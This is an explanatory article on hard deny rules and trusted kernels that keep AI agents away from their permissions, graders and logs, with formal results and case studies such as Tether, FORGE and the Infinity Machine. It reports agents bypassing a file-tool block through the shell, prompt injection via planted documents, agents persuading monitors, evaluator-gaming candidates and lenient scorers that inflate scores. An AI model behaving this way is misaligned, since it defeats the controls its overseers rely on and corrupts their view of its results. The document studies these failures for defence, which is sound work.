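# Hard deny rules in a trusted kernel: blocking classes of AI actions whatever reason is given

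## What a hard deny rule is and which information it ignores

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as editing a file or running a command, and the surrounding software carries them out. A hard deny rule blocks every action in a named class, and no argument, stated intention or permissive rule elsewhere in the system can override it. Operators, the people or organisations that run the agent and have the authority to change its rules, use hard deny rules mainly to block actions that would weaken their control, such as writing to the agent's permissions, the tests that grade it or the log of its actions. A trusted kernel, a small component that the agent cannot write to, enforces the rule by deciding whether a proposed action may go ahead.

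Suppose an agent is assigned to speed up a data-processing service. It finds that a logging module takes up a fifth of the running time and proposes to switch the module off. It attaches its measurements, adds that nobody has opened the logs for a month, and offers to switch the module back on if anything goes wrong. All of this may be true, but the kernel looks up the target, finds it in the protected core (the files and services that the agent may not change), and refuses without using the measurements.

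### The decision as a function

Write the kernel's decision as d(a, c, j), which takes the value "permit" or "refuse". Here a is the class of the action: what it acts on, which operation it performs, and who is asking. The content of the change is c, for instance the exact lines of code. The justification j covers any reason, plan, claim of consent or predicted benefit that comes with the request. A hard deny rule for a class a then amounts to one condition:

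d(a, c, j) = refuse, for every c and every j.

In the example, *a* is "the agent disables a component of the protected core". The decision is content-blind, meaning it stays the same whether the content is one changed setting or a rewritten module, and whether the justification is a benchmark or a plea.

Because a hard deny rule ignores the reason given for an action, an agent gains nothing by writing a better argument, and neither does an attacker who has planted instructions in a document that the agent read. The rule also refuses good changes, such as a repair to a logger that really is broken. Whoever writes the rule accepts that loss in advance for the whole class of actions, believing that mistakes in judging single cases would do more harm. There are formal proofs as well as intuitions on that question.

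The decision now depends only on a, so the kernel needs a way to determine the class without weighing the content. *Parallax* (2026), a security design for agents, does this with a first tier of rules that match only the type of action and the file path. Its sample policy always denies deletion of two files that define the agent's identity, but passes writes to those files to a later stage for evaluation. Deletes and writes therefore belong to different classes even when they target the same file.

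Shell commands, the typed instructions by which an agent can run almost any program, fit this scheme badly because one line of text can do several things. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) reports 64 denials over seven weeks of ordinary research work under rules that act on the command string. In 54 of them, the agent had chained several commands in one line and only one contained a guarded term, so the harmless commands were blocked too. None of the 64 blocked ordinary work on the protected files. A worse error is to miss a command that the rule should catch. Anthropic warns in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, that a rule for commands beginning with "git push", which uploads code, does not match the same operation when an option comes between the two words. That rule only triggers a request for human confirmation, but a rule that refuses commands with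 the same opening words would also miss that version.

### The agent's reasons, the text of the change and the user's wish

A rule that ignores the agent's reasons may still depend on the text of the change or on what the user has asked for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a rule, applied by a classifier, a second language model that judges the agent's proposed actions. Before the classifier runs, software removes the agent's prose and the output of its tools, leaving only the user's messages and the bare commands. Anthropic argues that the agent could otherwise persuade the classifier to approve an action, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly agreed earlier. Anthropic calls the result "reasoning-blind", but the classifier still examines the content of each command to work out what the command would really do.

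The classifier would probably stop the agent in the example, because it blocks disabling logging by default. Under Anthropic's documented order of precedence, however, most default blocks, including this one, are lifted if the user has directly and specifically described the action. "Turn off the logging module" would be specific enough, but "make the service faster" would not. Operators can put a rule in a stricter category, labeled "hard_deny" in the settings file, which the user's intent cannot override. Even then, a language model is comparing the text of a command with a rule written in ordinary prose. For actions that must never run, Anthropic points to a deny pattern in centrally managed settings, which blocks the action before it reaches the classifier. Of these mechanisms, the deny pattern is the closest to a hard deny rule in the sense of d(a, c, j).

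A rule can ignore all of this information and still allow an exception for an operator's credential. *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (Dobrin and Chmiel, 2026) describes a kernel that refuses changes to a system's safety-critical core unless the request carries a genuine token from the operator. With such a kernel, the operator could still have the slow logger switched off.

The token belongs to a, not j, because it is part of the answer to who is asking. The agent can write text claiming that the operator agrees, but it cannot produce a signature as long as it cannot read the signing key (an assumption that Dobrin and Chmiel state and did not test). A signed request from the operator is therefore a different class of action. A rule is "hard" if argument cannot change its decision, even if it lets some people make the change. Some rules are stricter and let nobody make it. When the kill switch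 is engaged, for example, Dobrin and Chmiel's kernel refuses even a request with a genuine token.

### The reference monitor

A rule restrains an agent only if something enforces it, and the problem of enforcement is much older than AI agents. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the work of a panel for the United States Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The panel worried less about outsiders than about a malicious user with a legitimate account, who could write a program that subverted the operating system from within. An AI agent with shell access is in much the same position as that user.

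The panel proposed the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach another program, data or a device against a list of authorised kinds of access. The list is like a table with a row for each subject (a user or program) and a column for each object, where the cells hold permissions such as "read" or "execute". In the running example, the cell for the agent and the logging module does not contain "disable".

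Anderson attached three requirements to the mechanism:

- It must be tamper-proof, since a check that its subjects can rewrite protects nothing.
- The system must always invoke it. If some programs may skip the check, they become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same requirements.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness someone can assure. Without that, nobody has grounds for believing that it works in every case.

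The report applied these requirements to a mainframe of the day, the HIS 635 with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But the operating system mostly ran with that confinement suspended when it did work for a program, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system could not serve as the check either, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was too large to analyse. Several break-in exercises had also succeeded against it.

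The panel doubted that hiring people to attack a system could prove it safe. If the attackers fail, it held, the system's security is still unknown. The same caution applies to a modern kernel whose designers report many attacks and no successful bypass.

The concept also assumes reliable identification of users, physical security, protected communications and properly working hardware, which Anderson listed as matters it does not cover. Of these, identification matters most for hard deny rules. If an agent can pass itself off as the operator, the kernel will apply the operator's rules to it.

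### Two kinds of kernel, and what else one has to trust

The word "kernel" has two meanings here. Anderson's report used "security kernel" for the software part of the reference monitor and its access controls, and the term "trusted kernel" for AI systems comes from that usage. An operating-system kernel is the privileged core of a system such as Linux, which manages memory, files and processes for every other program. A trusted kernel can also be an operating-system kernel, but often it is not. Dobrin and Chmiel's kernel is an ordinary process that runs separately from the agent. In *Infinity Machine* (2026), which describes a self-improving research agent, the kernel is the part of the software that the agent may not edit, including the scorers, the gate, the archive of earlier versions and the budget controls. Prompts, tools and skills are in an editable "genome".

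Hard deny rules can also run in the operating-system kernel. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling agents while they run, rates the operating-system kernel as a strong place to block forbidden actions, such as access to a sensitive file path, because a static rule can express them. It rates the operating-system kernel as unfit, on its own, for permitting actions because they match the user's intent, since it receives only low-level requests from programs and not their purpose. This limitation doesn't affect content-blind rules because they don't use the purpose of a request.

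Security always depends on the whole trusted computing base, which includes the kernel and all other hardware and software whose failure would break the guarantee. In the logging example, this includes the kernel's code, the file that lists the logging module as protected, the operating system and processor underneath, and wherever the operator keeps the signing key. Even a small, carefully checked kernel would give very little protection on a host that the agent controls. Dobrin and Chmiel acknowledge that they treat the host machine, the network path and the key storage as trusted.

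### Conflicting rules, broken checkers and unlisted actions

Agents usually run under many rules from several authors, and some will conflict. Deny-overrides resolves these conflicts by letting one matching deny rule override any number of matching allow rules. The permission layer in *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) works this way. A denial ends the evaluation at once and returns its reason, and an approval stands only if no rule denies the action.

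This is easy to get wrong. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a catalogue of design decisions for the software around a model, lists faults in which an old "always allow" overrides a newer deny rule, or the tools permitted to an add-on skill bypass a deny rule. Under the first fault, a user who once clicked "always allow" for configuration edits would have authorised shutting down the logger months in advance. The catalogue proposes testing every combination of rule, mode and answer to confirm that the strongest refusal always takes precedence.

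The checker itself can also break. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) calls a policy fail-closed if it denies the action when the enforcement path has an error, such as an unreachable policy store, and fail-open if it permits the action. The paper also distinguishes denial before an action from denial afterwards, which only withholds the result. Only denial beforehand can stop an irreversible action. For example, once the logger has stopped, hiding the confirmation message from the agent does not bring back the missing entries. Dobrin and Chmiel concede that because their kernel fails closed, an attacker who overloads it can cause a real outage, though not a bypass.

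When no rule mentions an action, the system still has to allow or refuse it. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to refuse anything not expressly allowed. They reasoned that a mistake in a list of permissions tends to block something legitimate, which people notice quickly, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to let something through, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

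A set of hard deny rules is a list of prohibitions, so it doesn't block a harmful action that the operator forgot to list. If the operator listed the logging module but forgot the service that copies its entries to storage, the agent can stop that service and no hard deny rule will match. Allowing only actions on a list of permitted ones would close the gap, but an agent with open-ended work needs many actions that nobody thought to list. Designers therefore tend to mix the two approaches. *Parallax* passes any action that matches no rule to a further tier of checks, and the layer in *Where Autonomy Belongs* leaves it to the host program's own permission procedure. The list of prohibitions then has to be complete only for the protected core, which is easier than foreseeing everything an agent might do.

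### Anderson's requirements applied to agents

In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) audited current agent defences against the 1972 requirements. Ring 0 is a processor's most privileged level, where an operating-system kernel runs. The title refers to their complaint that whatever the model outputs runs, by default, with the full authority of the user's account. They collected 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and found that 65 had no counterpart in agents. Most of those 65 were protections.

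In the audit, rules written into the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives) fail all three requirements. The model may not follow them, hostile text in the same input can override them, and nobody can establish in advance what a neural network will do with them. "Never switch off logging" in a prompt is therefore not a hard deny rule, however firmly it is worded. Hooks, which are programs that intercept each tool call before it runs, count as non-bypassable and tamper-proof but only partly verifiable. Sandboxes that confine the whole agent meet all three requirements.

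An outside check is non-bypassable only for the path it covers. In the same paper, Li and colleagues ran three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, in isolated containers. Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write outside the working directory even in the most permissive mode, but a shell command in that mode reached the same location under all three programs. When a real model drove Gemini CLI, it wrote the forbidden file through the shell in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had refused. Similarly, if a rule in the file tool protects a logger's settings, the agent can still stop the logger from the command line, so the kernel has to cover every route to the blocked effect.

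They also tested monitors that are themselves language models. Both products failed closed when the monitor's replies were malformed, empty or missing, in all ten combinations. But Codex CLI's reviewer receives the agent's justification along with the action, which makes j an input to the decision again, and the program stores the verdict in a file that the agent can write. Li and colleagues did not try to talk a monitor into approving something harmful, so they did not measure how much this matters in practice. The experiments used one model and particular product versions, with five runs for each real-model condition. Five runs are enough to show that a bypass exists but give only a rough estimate of how often it happens.

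Two other components cover cases that a gate cannot handle alone. A watchdog is an independent process or timer that refuses, halts or restarts when an expected signal does not arrive in time. With an audit log that the agent cannot alter, the operator can later discover an action that went around the gate.

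## Why refuse by class: what has been proved about judging changes

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic gate can examine each proposed change and let the good ones through without error when the programs it judges are unrestricted. An operator might install such a gate as an alternative to refusing a whole class of changes.

### A gate that must recognise improvements

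In their model an agent is a program p, and a proposed update is another program q. A score J stands for a program's true quality. It may depend on everything the program would ever do, so possibly no procedure can compute it. The gate V takes p and q, always finishes, and returns 1 (accept) or 0 (reject). An ideal gate would have two properties:

- Soundness: if V(p, q) = 1, then J(q) > J(p). The gate never accepts a change that fails to improve the agent.
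- Completeness: if J(q) > J(p), then V(p, q) = 1. The gate never rejects a real improvement.

No gate has both, even for a very crude score. Let J be 1 if the program, given the input 0, eventually stops and outputs 1, and let J be 0 otherwise. Suppose that a sound and complete V exists. Take a program p that outputs 0, so that J(p) = 0, and build a candidate q that does the following on input 0:

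1. It runs V on the pair (p, q).
2. If V accepts, q outputs 0.
3. If V rejects, q outputs 1.

If V accepts q, then q outputs 0 and is no better than p, so V is not sound. If V rejects q, then q outputs 1 and is better than p, so V is not complete. V always finishes, so it must either accept or reject q, and the supposed gate therefore cannot exist.

The program q has to run V on its own code. Kleene's recursion theorem, a classical result about computable functions, guarantees that programs can refer to themselves in this way. Moser and colleagues see q as the formal counterpart of an agent that games its evaluator, because q uses the gate's verdict to decide how to behave.

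The mathematics is old, as they acknowledge. Rice's theorem of 1953 established that no procedure can decide any nontrivial property of the function a program computes, and "better than p" is such a property. For any given gate, they construct an explicit candidate that defeats it, and they analyze which weaker demands a gate can meet. They also checked their three main theorems in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof.

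### Search, randomness, secrecy and time limits

A weaker demand is to find one improvement instead of classifying every candidate. A search procedure gets the code that generates the list of proposals and must return an improvement whenever the list contains one. Moser and colleagues construct a list on which this procedure fails. The first entry outputs 0 if the search selects it and 1 if not, and every other entry is a copy of p. The search either selects the first entry, which makes it a bad candidate, or passes over it and misses the only improvement.

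Making the gate random does not help either. If a gate flips coins and errs at most a third of the time on any input, a deterministic program can simulate every sequence of coin flips and take the majority verdict. That program would be a gate of the kind the theorem rules out. Hiding the gate's code makes it harder for an agent to construct the bad candidate, but the candidate still exists, and an agent that sees enough accepted and rejected proposals can learn to predict the gate.

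The guarantee holds again once the gate's designer sets limits in advance. The gate considers at most B proposals, limits the time for generating each one, and runs each candidate for at most T steps. It scores a candidate 1 only if the candidate outputs 1 within T steps. The gate can try every proposal within these limits, and it will return an improvement on the bounded score whenever one is available there.

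The self-referential trick fails here because the candidate runs out of time. To exploit the verdict, it would have to run the whole gate inside itself, but the gate simulates candidates for up to T steps and so takes longer than T steps to run. The candidate therefore scores 0. The limits may vary from case to case, as long as the gate can compute them before it starts.

A designer can also give up one of the two properties, keeping only soundness by rejecting every change or only completeness by accepting every change. The Gödel machine, a design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, falls between these extremes because it rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. Moser and colleagues show that, for their score, any gate that requires such a proof misses infinitely many real improvements, however good its proof system.

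### Checking the target of a change

A hard deny rule is easier to check. When the agent submits a patch, the kernel compares the list of files it changes with the list of protected files. Both lists are finite, so the comparison always ends and always gives the right answer. A gate can therefore be both sound and complete for the property "leaves the protected core unchanged".

The impossibility proof does not apply here because it needs a score that depends only on what a program computes, while the list of files a patch changes depends on the patch itself. A self-referential candidate could work out the kernel's verdict in advance, but nothing it did afterwards would remove a file from that list. In the notation d(a, c, j), the verdict depends only on a, so the kernel does not have to judge c.

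The kernel also blocks good changes to the core, such as the repair to a broken logger, because it acts as the gate that rejects everything within that class. The operator can still make the repair, because the theorems apply only to computable procedures that always finish. A gate that consults a human is not such a procedure, as Moser and colleagues point out, but the human may still judge wrongly.

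Accepting this drawback makes sense for the gate and the grader in particular, because all the theorems, including the one that restores the guarantee, treat the gate as fixed. If an accepted update could raise the time limit or edit the scoring code, the guarantee would hold only for the old gate, not the one used in the next round. The next round of tests may catch a wrongly accepted change that made an ordinary tool worse, but a change to the grader affects the tests themselves.

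Comparing lists of files can miss some writes to the grader. A patch to an unprotected file may contain code that writes to the grader when it runs, and no general procedure can predict whether a program will ever do that. The kernel can instead check each write when the program attempts it, when it only has to determine whether one known target is protected.

### Why the rule has to sit outside the program

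Anderson required a reference monitor to be tamper-proof. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, derive a similar requirement for programs that rewrite themselves. Their program has a body, which holds all the working parts, and an encoded description of that body. In each round the program simulates itself for a limited number of steps, an evaluator assesses the result, and a modification operator writes the successor.

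A completeness theorem for self-modifying programs rests on three assumptions: the program can recover its own source code exactly, it can compute where each part of that code begins and ends, and each round produces a complete successor that then runs in its place. Under these assumptions, a finite chain of rewrites can lead to any source code, and every program along the way can still modify itself.

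The program can replace even the part of itself that does the rewriting. It stores a new version of that part as inert data, redirects its starting point to the new version, and then overwrites the old one.

No safety rule written into the source is therefore permanent, because some chain of rewrites can change it. The evaluator might veto such changes, but its code is also part of the source, so another chain can remove the veto. Unconditional protection requires a boundary that the program cannot write to. Zhang and colleagues mention an external runtime, hardware or an institution as possible boundaries.

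The corollary shows that the architecture does not prevent a program from removing its safety rules, so the protection is only as durable as the program's current evaluator. It gives no reason to expect that a particular program will remove them. To reach every possible source code, the proof uses an evaluator that accepts everything and modification operators chosen for the purpose. By the paper's definitions, a program's stored evaluator and operator determine its next version, so a program in which these always leave the safety rules alone will never rewrite them.

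The model also assumes that an agent has complete access to its own code, which Zhang and colleagues say nobody has established for current language models. But an agent that can write to the file containing its deny rules can delete them, even if it can't read its own weights.

Zhang and colleagues call human and institutional oversight "presently the only" boundary of the required kind. That doesn't follow from the corollary, because an external runtime would also satisfy it. A separate process qualifies as long as the agent cannot change the process's code, its rules or the machine it runs on.

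### Which rules a monitor can enforce by watching one run

Even a monitor outside the agent has to decide from what the agent has done so far. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out exactly which policies a mechanism can enforce by watching a program run and stopping it before a violation. As Basin and colleagues (2012) summarise the result, the sequence of actions in a run must be enough to decide whether the run complies, and nothing bad may happen at any point in a compliant run. Policies that meet both conditions are safety properties.

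Schneider specified these policies with security automata, machines that read a program's actions one by one and change state as they go. When the automaton has no permitted move for the next action, the monitor stops the program. The rule "Never write to the grader" needs only one state, while "Never use the network after reading a secret file" needs two, because the monitor has to record whether the agent has read the file.

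A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that the agent eventually switches the logger back on. However long the logger has been off, the agent might still restore it in the next step. No finite record of the run therefore counts as a violation, so the monitor never reaches a point where it should intervene. If it stops the agent anyway, it only ensures that the agent never restores the logger.

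Adding a deadline lets a monitor with a clock detect a violation. The requirement "The agent switches the logger back on within ten minutes" fails at a definite moment, when the ten minutes run out. A monitor that can only stop things can then block the agent's further actions, but it still cannot restart the logger. The time limit T in the theorem above works similarly. The original score depends on whether a program eventually outputs 1, while the bounded score depends on whether it does so within T steps.

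Some monitors can do more than Schneider assumed. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theoretical study of tool-using agents, points to earlier work on edit automata, which can enforce a larger class of policies because they can hold back actions and reinsert them later. A kernel that only permits or refuses actions cannot do this. *VIGIL* (2026) stays within Schneider's class but covers rules about the order of tool calls over a whole run. It uses an automated logic solver to check each decision against the recorded calls.

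Information flow is outside the class for another reason. Whether information passes from one variable to another in a given run depends partly on what would happen in other runs, as *Enforceable Security Policies* explains. Determining whether an email reveals a secret, for example, requires knowing whether the agent would have written the same email if the secret had been different. The monitor observes only the email the agent wrote, so practical systems use a stricter rule that they can check, such as refusing to send anything after the agent has read the secret.

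### Adding rules under deny-overrides

Operators add rules over time. Under deny-overrides, a new deny rule cannot accidentally permit an action, and the proof is short.

Let R be a set of rules, each of which returns "allow", "deny" or nothing for an action x in a given state. The kernel refuses x if any rule returns "deny". It permits x if at least one rule returns "allow" and none returns "deny", and it uses a fixed default if no rule returns anything. Let P(R) be the set of permitted actions. Suppose we add a rule r that can return only "deny" or nothing.

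Claim: every action in P(R ∪ {r}) is also in P(R).

To prove this, suppose x is in P(R ∪ {r}). Then no rule returned "deny" for x, so r returned nothing. The remaining results are those of R alone, and the default is the same, so R also permits x.

A mistaken deny rule can therefore block too much, but it cannot allow an action that the earlier rules blocked. The proof relies on r being a pure deny rule and on the other rules returning the same results as before. Two systems from 2026 show why both conditions matter.

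*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that runs each of an agent's shell commands in a disposable layer over the file system. The monitor records the command's requests to the operating-system kernel, translates them into 11 kinds of abstract action such as "read", "copy" and "upload", and makes the effects permanent only if the policy permits every action.

Tether also attaches sensitivity labels to files. In one example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over it, and then repeats the upload command. Tether allows the first upload but refuses the second, because copying the inventory over the report also transferred its label. The decision depends on the file's history, but still not on the agent's reasons.

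Sistla and colleagues proved four properties of the policy language in Lean:

- Monotonicity: if a rule denies an action in some state, adding more rules of any kind does not reverse the denial.
- Required policies: if one policy requires another, a denial by the required policy stands whatever else the first policy contains.
- Order independence: changing the order of the rules never changes a decision.
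- State preservation: a refused action leaves the labels, the agent's privileges and the rest of the security state as they were.

Monotonicity in this sense protects denials made by existing rules, which is different from the claim proved above. A Tether rule has the form "if this condition holds then allow, else deny", so it can permit actions as well as refuse them. Suppose the default is to refuse and no rule mentions uploads. An operator who wants to tighten the policy adds a rule that allows uploads of public files and denies all other uploads. Public uploads, which the default used to block, now go through, so the set of permitted actions has grown even though the new rule reversed no earlier rule's denial.

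Because a refused attempt leaves the state unchanged, any sequence of actions that an agent can carry out after the operator adds a pure deny rule was already possible before. Suppose that a policy refuses network messages once the agent has read a secret file, and the operator adds a rule against reading the file. An attempt to read it now fails, the secret stays out of the agent's working memory, and the agent can then send a message that the old policy would have refused after the read. This is harmless, because under the old rules the agent could have skipped the read and sent the same message.

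Sistla and colleagues also proved seven properties of one policy with 24 rules, for sequences of any length. One is that the policy denies every action that would modify a protected system path, apart from listed exemptions. These proofs cover abstract actions, and nobody has proved that Tether always translates real commands into the right ones. The team tested the translation with generated programs and with an adversarial agent, whose success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions. One gap they fixed involved hard links, which give a file a second name. A kernel that protects a grader only under its usual name would have the same gap.

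*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) expresses policies in Datalog, a logic language developed for querying databases. Its monitor, FORGE, keeps a graph of messages, tool calls and results that records which events may have influenced which others. Before each action, FORGE collects the relevant facts and applies the rules until they produce no new conclusions.

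In FORGE's main example, an agent reads a vendor's document that contains planted instructions, reads a confidential file, and then tries to email someone outside the company. FORGE starts from the facts that the document is untrusted, that the file is sensitive, and that the email depends on both. One pair of rules marks the email as tainted because it depends on the document, and another pair marks it as carrying a secret because it depends on the file. A final rule denies any external message with both marks, so FORGE blocks the email. Because the number of facts is finite, the derivation always ends with a single answer.

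FORGE applies deny-overrides to the derived verdicts, but its rules can also refer to the absence of a fact. One example rule denies a protected call if there is no approval for it. If somebody adds a rule that derives approvals in more cases, the denial disappears, although nobody has changed a deny rule or added an allow rule. The second condition of the proof can fail in this way, so anyone who reviews changes to such a policy has to examine the helper rules as well.

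Palumbo and colleagues state that their guarantee requires FORGE to intercept every relevant action and to have accurate facts about it. They also exclude any policy that lets the agent modify that policy. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks through planted instructions, adding FORGE to a defence that repeats the user's request reduced successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%. The share of tasks the agent completed when nobody was attacking also fell, from 83.7% to 62.5%. A rule that refuses a whole class of actions can prevent the agent from completing many ordinary tasks when those tasks often require actions in that class.

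### Where reviewing content still helps

Reviewing content may still be useful, because the impossibility theorems concern the worst case over all possible programs. Moser and colleagues say that the theorems do not show any particular system to be broken. The guarantee holds again for a test suite with a time limit and a finite number of candidates, at least for the score the tests measure. How well a given reviewer works on the changes it actually receives has to be measured.

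Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded sessions of coding agents from two benchmarks. Tether blocked all 344 attacks in the comparison and interrupted 4.7% of the harmless sessions. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a language model reviews each action, caught 91.6% of the attacks and interrupted 9.7% of the harmless sessions. When given Tether's policy as text, it caught 89.2% of the attacks and interrupted 3.5% of the harmless sessions. Neither version of auto mode detected attacks hidden inside scripts.

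The comparison favours Tether, however, because it includes only sessions in which Tether can model every action, and because the researchers had refined their policy using benchmark sessions. They also report that 28.2% of sessions on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other require a language model to inspect the content. For example, an agent may insert malicious code into a file that it has permission to edit. Such an edit has the same target and operation as a legitimate one, so a rule that ignores content cannot distinguish them.

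This makes it sensible to use hard deny rules for the protected core and to review content elsewhere, as the Infinity Machine's gate does. But even with this combination, an agent can get worse while the gate works as designed. Moser and colleagues construct an example that works for any even number of tasks. With ten tasks, the initial program solves all of them correctly but too slowly for the time limit, so its true score is 10 and its measured score is 0. Each update makes the program fast on one task and wrong on another. After five updates, all accepted by the gate, the measured score has risen to 5 and the true score has fallen to 5.

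No update in this sequence touches the gate or depends on its verdict, so a rule that protects the gate would block none of them. Moser and colleagues recommend periodically repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit, which would count the slow correct answers and reveal the loss. They leave open how much damage an agent could do between these evaluations if it adapted to the schedule.

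## The Infinity Machine and Ouroboros: agents that edit their own code

A Gödel machine needs a proof before each rewrite of its own code, but nobody can supply one for most changes to a working AI system. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test. Its system starts with a single coding agent and keeps an archive of that agent's working descendants. In each round, the system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few children. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposes a feature it lacks, and writes that feature into a copy of its own code. The copy joins the archive if it compiles and can still edit code.

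Over 80 rounds, the system's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software repair tasks, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The agents could rewrite their tools, prompts and workflow, but not the procedure that maintains the archive and picks the parents. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future work could let the agents edit that procedure too. The Infinity Machine and Ouroboros, both from 2026, instead treat the choice of what the agent may not edit as a safety decision.

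### The genome and the kernel

An independent researcher built and ran the Infinity Machine in October 2026. It works on research problems whose answers a program can check, such as finding a smaller circuit for a given quantum state. In its discovery loop, each agent spends up to an hour writing and running its own search code. In its self-improvement loop, a meta agent edits the instructions and tools those agents use.

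The editable genome contains prompts, tools, skills, a playbook of lessons from earlier runs, and the procedure that the meta agent follows, so the meta agent can change how it makes changes. The kernel holds the scorers, the gate, the archive, the budget controls, the hidden test data, the policy on what may change, and the component that chooses the model and search strategy. Under *Infinity Machine*'s rule for the split, anything the agent may have a legitimate reason to change belongs in the genome, unless it would let the agent change its own grade.

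The agents work in sandboxes that contain the genome and the public data for a task. The scorers, the hidden data, the credentials and the kernel's code are outside the sandboxes, so an agent can't read or overwrite them. The kernel keeps its own record of the agents' tool calls instead of relying on what the agents report, and it scores each finished solution in a separate sandbox.

Each solution gets a public score, which later agents can see, and a private score, which no agent sees. When a task has hidden data, the private score is the one that counts. In an astronomy task, for example, it depends on whether the dips in a star's brightness predicted for a claimed planet appear in later observations. Problems with an exact mathematical check don't need hidden data, so their two scores are the same.

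### The gate, step by step

To change the genome, the meta agent submits one edit together with a manifest, which sets out the evidence for a weakness, its supposed cause and the improvements that the edit should bring. The gate begins with a policy check that has three conditions:

- Every changed file lies in the genome.
- Every file that belongs to the kernel is identical to the original, byte for byte.
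- The edit changes at most 12 files.

This check doesn't consider the content of an edit, so correcting a spelling mistake in a scorer's comments fails the second condition, just as rewriting the scorer would. The kernel ignores the manifest at this stage but later compares its predictions with the results, and calls on a meta agent less often if its predictions keep failing.

If the edit passes, the kernel measures it against the incumbent, the version of the genome now in use. Both versions attempt two sets of small programming tasks. The held-in set consists of parsing a data file, planning a short route and colouring a graph. The held-out set, merging intervals and packing bins, guards against edits that suit only the held-in tasks. Let h, o and k be the incumbent's held-in score, held-out score and cost, and let h′, o′ and k′ be the same quantities for the edited version. The gate requires:

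h′ ≥ h − 0.03, o′ ≥ o − 0.03 and k′ ≤ 1.5k.

The margin of 0.03 allows for chance variation between runs. An edit that meets these conditions but gains more than 0.3 takes effect only after a human has reviewed it.

Suppose that the incumbent scores 0.60 on the held-in tasks and 0.62 on the held-out tasks, and that its runs cost $3.00. An edit then needs at least 0.57 and 0.59, at a cost of no more than $4.50. Four invented edits show how the conditions work together:

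| Edit | Files changed | Held-in | Held-out | Cost | Gate's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better search tool plus a repaired scorer | 3 genome, 1 kernel | (0.80) | (0.81) | ($2.40) | Refuse without scoring |
| Clearer prompt | 2 genome | 0.64 | 0.60 | $3.90 | Accept |
| Playbook notes about the held-in tasks | 1 genome | 0.72 | 0.56 | $3.10 | Reject |
| New planning tool | 5 genome | 0.93 | 0.94 | $3.30 | Wait for human review |

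The figures in brackets are what the tests would have measured for the edit with the repaired scorer. It would have beaten the incumbent on both sets of tasks and cost less, but it is never tested because one of its four files belongs to the kernel. The meta agent can resubmit the search tool separately, but the repair to the scorer has to wait for the operator.

Checking the files before running any tests prevents an edit from being scored by code it includes. It also saves time and money, since the one real edit the gate graded took 57 minutes and cost $8.22.

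The clearer prompt scores 0.02 lower on the held-out tasks, which is within the margin, and costs 1.3 times as much as the incumbent. The playbook notes raise the held-in score by 0.12 but lower the held-out score by 0.06, twice the allowed drop. The planning tool meets every limit, but its gains of 0.33 and 0.32 are suspiciously large. They could come from a real breakthrough or a weakness in the tests, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

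The impossibility theorem for gates that judge unrestricted programs does not apply to these measurements, because they use time limits and a finite list of tasks. But the scores cover only five small tasks, each run once.

### The one edit that reached the gate

The gate graded only one self-written change, a set of four playbook entries that the system derived from its first 16 runs on research problems. The entries included an instruction for agents to use earlier notes to list the approaches already tried, then pick a new one. They also included a warning that faster progress on a substitute measure has no value unless that measure tracks the real score.

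With these entries, the held-in score rose from 0.927 to 0.944 and the held-out score stayed at 1.000. The entries led the agents to run more experiments, and the cost rose from $2.72 to $5.50. That is 2.02 times the incumbent's cost, so the gate rejected the edit. The gain of 0.017 is smaller than the margin for noise and comes from a single run of each task, so it may not be real. *Infinity Machine* leaves it to human judgement whether such an improvement would be worth twice the money.

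All of the system's discoveries therefore came from the genome that the operator wrote at the start. The discoveries include four results beyond the published state of the art in quantum information. The paper states that there is no evidence yet of the system improving itself on these problems.

The playbook is in the genome, so this edit was always going to pass the policy check. The refusal of kernel edits is therefore untested in practice, although the check is simple enough that a reader can see what it should do. The operator saw no attempts to read hidden data or escape from a sandbox, but did not search the logs systematically for them.

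The operator did change the kernel during the experiments. Each agent receives a named search strategy from a list in the kernel, such as "make one safe improvement" or "replace the core algorithm". On difficult mathematical problems, some of the original strategies led agents to return the existing record unchanged. The operator wrote new strategies for mathematics, and the first session that used them improved a bound on an open problem in quantum computing. New strategies for machine learning also preceded a better result.

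A list of search strategies does not affect how the kernel grades a solution, so by the paper's rule it could have been in the genome. The paper proposes letting the meta agent suggest strategies through the gate in future. The drawbacks of a hard deny rule depend largely on where the designer draws the boundary. Here the boundary kept the agent away from something useful that posed no obvious threat to the grader.

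### A protected grader can still be wrong

Agents got undeserved scores from lenient scorers four times, usually within one round of the search. Two of these cases were in the astronomy task. After the first, the operator tightened the scorer and rescored the same list of claimed discoveries. The public score fell from 94.5 to 30.5, and the private score from 77.5 to 21.75. Hidden data had not prevented the inflation because the same lenient scorer had produced both scores.

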